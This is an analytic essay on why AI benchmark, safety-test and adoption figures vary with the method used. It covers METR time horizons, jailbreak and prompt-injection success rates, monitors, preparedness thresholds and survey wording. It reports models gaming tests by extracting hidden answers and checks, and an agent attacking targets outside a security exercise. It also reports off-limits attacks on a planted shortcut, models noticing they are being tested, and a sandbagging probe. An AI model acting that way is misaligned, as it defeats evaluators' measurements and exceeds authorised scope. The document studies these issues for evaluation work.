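Both arguments seem right, and they concern different uses of the score. The Standard harness is better for ranking models, though the same rules do not affect every model equally. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning probably loses more when the harness discards it. The Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what a customer can get from Astra, but every effort level already scores above 96% with it, so it can no longer measure much improvement.

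Harnesses that offer more tools change scores even more. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, compares that score for Claude Opus 5 with the model's official 30.16%. The Strands harness let the model write and run programs, which ARC Prize does not allow by default. Strands also ran 25 games, apparently the public ones, while the official score comes from games that ARC Prize keeps off the internet. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so the choice of games may not have helped Strands, but anyone can study the public games in advance and tune a harness to them. Human testers had no code interpreter, so the Strands result is a poor basis for comparing Opus 5 with people.

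### Budgets

More tokens allow an agent to try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. OpenAI's playbook cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on cyber ranges by up to 59%. If this is a relative gain, an agent that completed 10 steps of an attack with the smaller budget would complete about 16 with the larger one. If the gain were spread evenly over the tenfold increase, each doubling of the budget would improve performance by about 15%. Two evaluators could therefore report results about 15% apart for the same model if one used twice the other's budget.

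Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the best result in that test does not show the model's limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under a stated harness and budget, and suggests also reporting the expected cost per success. For example, an agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts at $20 per attempt costs an average of $400 per success, while one that succeeds in 50% of attempts at $500 per attempt costs $1,000. An attacker who can tolerate repeated failures would therefore spend less per success with the lower-scoring agent.

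Reasoning effort is also a form of budget, and a developer can test at a level it does not sell. According to TNW, OpenAI changed Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5% after Astra launched. The higher score reflects a reasoning level Sol's customers cannot buy. But more effort does not always cost more. In the Standard harness, Astra's run at max effort cost about half as much as its run with none.

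A spending cap can affect a comparison if the evaluator does not apply it to every model. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run on the semi-private games (those it keeps unpublished but sends to developers' servers during a test) to $10,000. All twelve of Astra's published runs cost more than that. If ARC Prize stopped earlier models at the cap, some of Astra's lead over them comes from a larger budget.

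The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the amount of spending at which an AI agent and human experts achieve the same improvement, and the agent is cheaper only below that amount. Unlike a single score, this method shows how results change with the budget. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, at a cost of roughly $2,500. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

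### Partial credit and missing tasks

Scores on tasks with many steps also depend on whether unfinished tasks earn partial credit. Suppose each task has 20 steps, an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step, and the first failure ends the attempt. On average, the agent will finish 36% of the tasks but complete 61% of the steps, and a developer could report either number as the score.

Giving partial credit for unfinished tasks can reverse a ranking. If agent A finishes 40 of 100 tasks and makes no progress on the rest, it scores 40% with or without partial credit. If agent B finishes 20 tasks and completes three fifths of each of the other 80, it scores 20% when only finished tasks count and 68% with partial credit. Counting only finished tasks is more useful to someone who wants to delegate whole tasks. Partial credit is more informative about progress on tasks that no model can yet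 finish, and about dangerous tasks where a half-completed attack already does harm.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many moves a player makes compared with a human baseline, not only on how many games the player solves. ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. Someone who assumed people score 100% would misread Astra's 62.7% as far below human level.

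Tasks that an evaluator could not run pose a similar problem. If a model solves a share $s$ of the $n$ tasks it attempted, out of $N$ in the benchmark, its score on the full set lies between

$$\frac{sn}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{sn + (N-n)}{N}$$

When a test leaves out some tasks, the possible scores on the full set span a range as wide as the share of tasks left out. OpenAI's test of o3 left out 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the range was 4.6 percentage points.

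Evaluators have different rules for tasks that failed to run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks tasks without output as incorrect. Under that rule, a score of 70% on 477 tasks would become 66.8% on all 500. Leaving out the 23 missing tasks keeps the score at 70%, which is the better estimate if their failure to run is unrelated to their difficulty. But large software projects are probably harder both to set up and to repair. If the model would have solved only 40% of the missing tasks, its full score would be 68.6%, slightly below a rival with 69% on all 500. The simplest remedy is to rescore the rival on the same 477 tasks, which requires the rival's result for each task.

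### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's best-known measure describes an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first has people with relevant expertise do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

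$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human working time for a task, $p(t)$ the model's chance of completing it, and $\beta$ a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is $h$, because at $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half.

If a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and $\beta$ is 1, it completes 33% of 16-hour tasks, 67% of four-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR publishes both horizons, so readers have to check which one a chart uses. Neither measures how long the model runs without stopping, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out; a model might complete an eight-hour task in minutes.

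Fitting a time horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the best models now complete some of the hardest tasks in the set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but the interval is wide enough that the true gap could be much smaller or much larger.

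The human times are uncertain too. METR generally uses the average time of the people who succeeded at a task, and an estimate where nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon shrinks by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast horizons have grown than of how long a task any one model can do. A possible exception, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR may have given the harder tasks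 to more skilled people.

### Three ways to count cheating

Some agents pass tests without doing the work. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one of METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden checks for its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

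METR's standard rule is to count attempts in which the model cheats as failures. An evaluator could also count them as successes, since the scorer accepted them, or leave them out. The choice matters most if models cheat more often on long tasks. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people four hours. It completes 16 honestly, fails two and cheats on two. In 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it completes six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight.

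| Cheating attempts | Success on 4-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 16 of 20 = 80% | 6 of 20 = 30% | 9.5 hours |
| Left out | 16 of 18 = 89% | 6 of 12 = 50% | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 18 of 20 = 90% | 14 of 20 = 70% | 38 hours |

The largest figure calculated from the same 40 attempts is four times the smallest. It also depends on extending the curve far beyond the longest task in the set.

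The range for Sol was much wider. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

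For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's playbook reports that METR's first horizon estimate was about 13 hours, and that it fell to about 6 after people reviewed the successes and removed those that came from reward hacking. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the horizon nearly doubled, from about 6 hours to 11.3, if cheating counts as failure for both models, and grew more than twentyfold if it counts as success for both. Comparing GPT-5.4's 13 hours with Sol's 11.3 mixes the two treatments and makes the newer model look slightly worse.

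Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as asked. It can understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures only how often the model passes the scoring check. That may interest a security team, since finding hidden files is a skill. But it makes the time horizon meaningless, because extracting the answer to a 16-hour task is not 16 hours' worth of work.

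Excluding attempts in which the model cheated is meant to estimate how it would perform if it never cheated. The estimate is sound only if the model, without cheating, would do as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, and it may well cheat most where it is stuck. This is the missing-task problem again, except that the model's own behaviour determines which tasks are missing. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task would be a better way to measure honest ability.

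METR's rule is the best of the three for a published horizon, but it works only if the evaluator catches the cheating. An attempt with undetected cheating counts as a success, so an evaluator who reviews fewer attempts will tend to publish a longer horizon. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators can therefore apply the same rule to the same model and get different horizons.

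### Longer tasks and real work

METR updated its measure in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of the new evaluations. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One new task was to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

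Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about three and a half times Sol's 11.3 hours, but Sol was measured on the previous set of tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the new ones. A fair comparison would require re-evaluating Sol on the new set, just as METR re-evaluated models when it last expanded the set.

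Critics doubt that any such horizon applies to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR itself acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in several ways. For example, a program can score every task, and none requires dealing with other agents.

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the period up to October. A rough fit of METR's curve to those two points gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with 11.3 hours for Sol and perhaps a week for Astra. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents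 can do in practice.

The gap is large enough that Naam is probably right about the direction. Its size is harder to interpret, because OpenAI estimated the human times instead of measuring them and did not use a fixed set of tasks. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers gave their agents only these two kinds of task, the same agents would succeed 68% of the time when four fifths of the tasks were monitoring and 36% when four fifths were coding.

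## Safety test results: attackers, safeguards and thresholds

Developers also test how easily people could misuse a model. Testers send requests that the model should refuse, often reworded or disguised to get past its safety training (a "jailbreak"), and count the harmful answers. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work. Some developers report a refusal rate instead, and the two need not add up to 100%, because a model can comply with a request without producing anything harmful. Both figures depend on which requests the testers chose, how skilled and persistent the attacker was, which safeguards were on, who judged the answers, and whether the percentage is of attempts, requests or conversations.

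### Attempts, requests and conversations

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, the equivalent of pass@k. If attempts are independent, a 5% success rate per attempt becomes 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%, over 10 attempts and 99% over 100. Two developers with equally robust models could publish 5% and 99% if one reports the success rate per attempt and the other reports the share of requests for which at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

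As with benchmark problems, the conversion fails when some requests are much easier to get through than others. The average success rate per attempt is 5% in every row of this table.

| How success varies between requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Half have a 10% chance, half have none | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| One in twenty always succeeds, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

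Attempts also affect each other. An attacker learns from failures, so the tenth attempt may be better than the first. The developer can respond by blocking the account or making the model more cautious with that user. One discovery can also make many requests succeed at once. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators describes how experts at UK AISI found a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. A discovery like that could take the success rate on such a set from close to zero one day to close to 100% the next.

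OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. In OpenAI's own test, the defence's average success rate per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an 18-fold drop in failures. Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools, allowed 15 attempts per scenario and estimated that at least one would succeed in 8.5% of cases with Astra and 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a threefold improvement. The two results do not conflict, because they used different attacks and units, but they give very different impressions of the progress. The single-attempt rate cannot be calculated from the 15-attempt figure alone. For Astra it could be as low as 0.6%, if all scenarios were equally vulnerable, or as high as 8.5%, if the defence always failed in some scenarios and never in the rest.

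OpenAI's mental-health tests use long simulated conversations, but the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists 91.3% for self-harm. If every conversation had ten replies, the share of conversations with at least one violation could be anywhere from 8.7%, if every reply in the affected conversations broke policy, to 87%, if no conversation had more than one violation. A parent or regulator would probably find the share of conversations with a violation more useful.

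### Two conditions for a valid comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers might have, and the conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. Two rates can support a claim about relative safety when the underlying probabilities would be worth comparing even if known exactly (conceptual coherence) and the reported rates measure those probabilities well (measurement validity).

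Chouldechova and colleagues' example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attack methods on one of Meta's Llama 2 models, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with 89% had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the other had one. With 392 answers, a request with only a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once 98% of the time. They liken comparing the two rates to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

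They also tested how much repetition achieves without an attack method. They took 160 requests from another study, collected 50 answers to each from a smaller Llama 2 model, and counted a request as a success if any answer passed the judge. The success rate was 83%. In the original study, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on that model, with a different judge. Any study that reports the best of many attempts should therefore show that its method beats plain repetition.

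The same 160 requests illustrate a failure of validity. The original study presented them as violations of AI companies' usage policies, but some were innocuous, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models should answer acceptable questions, so much of the reported success rate may not reflect safety failures.

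The judge, which is often another language model, causes errors of its own. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge recognises a share $T$ of the real successes and it wrongly flags a share $F$ of the failures, the expected reported rate is

$$T\alpha + F(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rates are both 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures imply that $T$ and $F$ are 76% and 16% for the first system and 90% and 30% for the second. The judge makes as many mistakes on one system as on the other, but more of those on the second are false alarms. One research group saw this kind of difference in practice, when its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely did so with other models.

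False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If grading detects 90% of real successes ($T$) and wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes ($F$), true success rates of 1% and 0.1% would be measured as 3.9% and 3.1%, almost erasing a tenfold difference in safety. A tester who knew $T$ and $F$ for each model could correct for this, but studies rarely report them.

### The same models in different system cards

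OpenAI's system cards show how much scores can change even when the company, benchmark name and models stay the same. The table compares OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), from March, with the GPT-5.5 Instant card from May. Each figure is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policy. The May card calls the graphic violence category "gore", but OpenAI says only the name changed.

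| Model | Nonviolent illicit behaviour, March | Nonviolent illicit behaviour, May | Graphic violence, March | Graphic violence, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 65.6% | 90.7% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 83.2% | 94.7% | 85.2% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.1% | 92.7% | 78.1% | 86.7% |

On nonviolent illicit behaviour, GPT-5.3 Instant is 26.5 points better than GPT-5.1 Instant in the March card and 2 points better in the May card. On graphic violence, it is the worst of the three models in March and the best in May. Chance may explain part of this, since OpenAI considered the March decline on graphic violence to have low statistical significance.

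Both cards say that comparison values come from the latest versions of earlier models and "may vary slightly from values published at launch". A 25-point change is larger than this note suggests, and a newer version of the model is only one possible cause. OpenAI's Astra card also warns that policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable. The cards do not separate these causes, so the safest comparison is between models in the same table. Scores from different companies are even harder to compare because each company tests with its own policy, requests and graders.

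Even within one table, the choice of requests can favour the newest model. OpenAI built these benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. It also had automated attackers write the fixed jailbreak set in the Astra card to defeat earlier models. Suppose an old and a new model are equally robust, and each fails against a random 5% of attacks. If the testers keep only the attacks that defeated the old model, the old model will score 0% and the new one 95%.

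OpenAI reports in a separate post that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company built that set in the same way, some of the 32.5-point gap comes from selection. Astra also does better than its predecessors in a test on the Astra card where attackers adapt to each model's replies over several turns. This result is better evidence of a real improvement because every model faces attacks aimed at it.

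### Which safeguards were on

A deployed model is usually only one layer of protection. Companies add classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content and can block it, and may suspend accounts. OpenAI published results with and without its automated monitors for a difficult set of artificial requests about biological weapons and related research. The last column shows the share of the model's failures that the monitors caught.

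| Model | Safe responses, model alone | Safe responses, with monitors | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 89.4% | 97.4% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 81.3% | 94.9% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 48.1% | 92.3% | 85% |

Without monitors, GPT-5.5 Instant failed about five times as often as GPT-5.4 Thinking, and with monitors, about three times as often. The figures with monitors are closer to what a customer could get out of the product, while the figures without them matter if someone finds a way around the monitors. Comparing one company's 48% with another's 92% would be meaningless unless both had tested the same layers of their systems.

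Testers who want to know what a model can do often switch off its classifiers. The results then show the model's underlying ability rather than how the public product behaves. OpenAI (2026) describes tests that UK AISI began in July on simulated computer networks, with the cyber classifiers disabled and internet access enabled. UK AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved another company's models. The companies can't be ranked on these counts without the number of runs for each, because the rates would be equal if the other company's models had 8.5 times as many runs.

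UK AISI suggested that unclear instructions may have contributed, since nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. Its later tests of Astra support this. The tests simulated difficult security challenges in which the internet appeared to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Changing the instructions cut the rate about 30-fold, so a comparison between models needs the same instructions as well as the same safeguards.

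### Refusals in tests of capability

A refusal is the result the developer wants in a jailbreak test, but in a test of dangerous knowledge it prevents the evaluator from telling whether the model would have got the question right. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.3%, or 38 correct answers, on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems related to biological threats. OpenAI also publishes a "refusal-adjusted" score of 90%, which counts refusals and incomplete safe answers as correct, so there must have been 16 of these.

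| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 38 of 60 = 63.3% |
| Left out | 38 of 44 = 86.4% |
| Correct answers | 54 of 60 = 90.0% |

The expert baseline is 80%, and whether Astra passes it depends on how refusals are scored. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, publishes "refusal-corrected" scores, which exclude refused questions. The two names are nearly the same but refer to different rows of the table.

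OpenAI's method gives a cautious upper bound on ability, which is sensible for deciding on safeguards. It is a poor measure of progress, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to more frequent refusals. For its most demanding biology tests, OpenAI instead reports results from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. This avoids most of the problem, but outsiders seldom have access to such a version.

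### High and Critical

Developers condense such results into risk levels. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, uses the levels High and Critical in several fields but defines them differently in each.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering cycle without human intervention |
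| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

In biology, the definition of High depends on who receives the model's help. In cybersecurity, it depends on how much of an attack the model can automate, so the two kinds of High don't measure danger on a common scale.

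Deciding whether a model has reached a level takes judgement as well as measurement. For High in biology, OpenAI compares a model's scores on four tests with results from human experts. Astra exceeded the expert results on three of the four, but on one of those three only after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it treats Astra as High, and says laboratory studies with people might change this conclusion. For Critical, it set most of the provisional pass marks after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting them was difficult.

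The thresholds can also change. In May, OpenAI compared scores on a virology test with the median expert's 22.1%. In September, it used 31%, an estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile. A score of 25% would be above the first threshold but below the second. The number of questions also fell from 350 to 322.

In cybersecurity, no test score corresponds directly to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI said in May that excelling on all three of its main cyber tests was necessary for High but not sufficient. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical for Astra. By 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on one of the benchmarks behind that decision, even at the lowest reasoning effort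 tested, but OpenAI suspects that the model's knowledge of old vulnerabilities inflated the score.

"Cannot rule out", "treated as" and "reaches" express different degrees of confidence, and a list of models by level loses that distinction. A level also may not describe the product as sold. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity because of its scores at very high reasoning effort, although customers get it at low effort. This caution makes sense for choosing safeguards, but it means that two models at the same level may have very different capabilities and that an unrated model may not be safe.

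### Low scores and models that notice the test

A low rate of bad behaviour can mean that the model is safe, that the test was too weak to provoke the behaviour, or that the model refused to take part. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, the testers used very hard security problems and planted a tempting shortcut in equipment that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the test can provoke the behaviour, and Astra solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately, so it did not refuse them all. However, the test covers only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that zero attacks on them do not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

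If a test finds no failures in $n$ independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 3% for 100 runs and 0.015% for 20,000.

A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, in GPT-5.5. It gave the model reason to think that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But according to OpenAI's playbook, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of otherwise similar samples without the incentive. The 52% is a rate of apparent awareness, not of sandbagging. It makes the correct answers less reassuring, since the model may have answered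 honestly only because it suspected a test.

Awareness rates can also mislead when they come from different tests. In Apollo's later tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, so awareness rose by about half. Comparing Astra's rate with the earlier figure of 52% for GPT-5.5 would wrongly suggest that awareness had fallen. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because awareness was so high and testing lasted only three days.

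Developers can sometimes estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested could affect results. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. If noticing a test always made Astra behave well and never changed Sol's behaviour, Astra would have to notice in about 53% of tasks to account for the whole gap. Astra had 53% fewer flags than Sol across all tasks, and 57% fewer after excluding tasks where either model expressed awareness. Expressed awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

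Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In UK AISI's simulated security challenges, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are simulated, the 12% rate overstates how often it would attack them on a real network. In earlier security incidents, however, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted out of scope.

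## Surveys and usage shares: how the question sets the answer

Figures for how many firms use AI, or how much of a company's work AI does, come from asking people or from sorting records into categories. A small change in the question or the categories can change the figure as much as a new harness changes a benchmark score.

### The Census question

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which it runs every two weeks. The results represent all US employers except farms, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). The Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

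The old wording left out many uses of AI. The Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, lists writing marketing material, organising tax information and brainstorming new products among them. A bakery that used a chatbot for all three could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

| Period | Wording | Share of firms using AI | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% to 10% | 6.3 |
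| September to November 2025 | Changes from old to new | 10% to 17.3% | 7.3 |
| November 2025 to May 2026 | Any business function | 17.3% to at most 20% | up to 2.7 |

Reported AI use rose more than fivefold from one end of the table to the other. It rose 2.7-fold under the old question wording and by at most a sixth under the new one. The largest single increase, close to half of the total, came when the wording changed.

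A little of that step was probably real growth. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fits a trend to the old series alone and finds that adoption was rising by 4.4 points a year from August 2024. The last observation under the old wording was on 5 October, about six weeks before the change, so the trend would have added about half a point. That leaves nearly seven points for the wording. (Poleg chose the point where the trend steepens by searching the data, and calls the result exploratory.)

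The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It takes the relationship in European countries between AI use for production and AI use for any purpose, and applies it to the United States. On that basis, the share of US firms using AI is about the same as in the Netherlands, one of Europe's leaders, and the survey question largely explains the low US figures that had puzzled researchers.

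*The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, from the expense-software company Ramp, treats the old figure as a mistake, which is only partly fair. A firm that used AI solely in its accounts department correctly answered no. But Ramp also points out that many respondents find "goods and services" vague, and that a software company might not know how to answer. Firms that answered wrongly because of this confusion were miscounted even under the Bureau's own definition, and nobody knows how many there were.

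The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. At the start of 2025 about 9% expected to, and by the end of June actual use had reached roughly that level. Under the new wording, firms have, if anything, been a little too optimistic. Between 20% and 23% expected to use AI within six months, but actual use stayed between 17% and 20% up to May 2026.

### Firms, workers and respondents

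In a survey published in early 2025 by McKinsey, a consultancy, 78% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. McKinsey had collected the answers in July 2024, when the Census figure was about 5%.

Wording accounts for some of the gap, since the Bureau's newer question resembles McKinsey's and gives 17% to 20%. Company size accounts for more. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 37% use among firms with 250 or more employees, and 42% of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue above $500 million. But even the Bureau's figure for large firms is 41 points below McKinsey's, although it dates from nearly two years later.

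The rest probably comes from who answered. The Bureau samples US firms and weights the replies to represent all of them. McKinsey surveyed individuals in 101 countries and weighted their answers by each country's share of world output. Two people at the same company could both count in McKinsey's survey, and people whose employers use AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. The Bureau also asks only about the last two weeks. The published totals don't show how much each of these differences matters.

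The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* accurately describes the 78% as a share of people reporting on their employers, but readers who repeat the figure can easily misstate it as a share of companies, or of workers who use AI.

Weighting alone can change the reported adoption rate. In a hypothetical economy, 9,900 firms have 10 workers each, and 18% of them use AI. Another 100 firms have 2,000 workers each, and 37% of them use AI. If every firm counts equally, the adoption rate is 18.2%, because almost all the firms are small. If firms are weighted by their number of workers, the rate is 30.7%, which is the share of workers whose firm uses AI. If one in five workers at those firms uses it personally, the share of workers who use AI is about 6%.

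The Bureau has begun to measure these quantities separately. From November 2025 to February 2026, its survey included a longer set of AI questions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers to study adoption at the level of firms, business functions and worker tasks.

### Counting users

AI companies' counts of their own users can also differ in what they measure. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. It has since claimed a "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users, and the word "collective" suggests a total across several products.

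If the later figure adds together the users of more than one product, the two numbers do not give a growth rate for ChatGPT. Suppose 1 billion people use ChatGPT in a week and 200 million use a second product. The sum is 1.2 billion, but if everyone who uses the second product also uses ChatGPT, it counts 200 million people twice. ChatGPT would then have grown by 25% from its 800 million users in October 2025, while the combined figure would suggest 50%. To compare the two numbers, a reader would need ChatGPT's own count for the later date, or a statement that OpenAI removed the overlap.

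The number of weekly users can also differ from the number of people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, counts login credentials for people who log in and browser cookies for those who don't. Someone who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in is therefore counted twice. This has little effect on a trend if people's login habits stay constant, but it would distort a comparison with a rival that requires all users to log in.

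### Code written by AI

Software companies publish the share of their code that AI writes. Google has put its share at 75% of new code, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share at more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. These figures are hard to compare because the companies have defined their numerators and denominators in very different detail.

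| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 75% | AI-generated code that engineers approved | New code | Unit, projects covered, treatment of edited code |
| Anthropic, over 80% | Lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | Lines merged to production | Number of lines it cannot attribute, treatment of edited code |
| Anthropic's leaders, 90% or more | Code by Claude, with scripts and experiments | All code of these kinds | The count behind the estimate, if there is one |
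| Microsoft, about 30% (April 2025) | Code that AI generates | Code at the company | Unit, period, projects covered |

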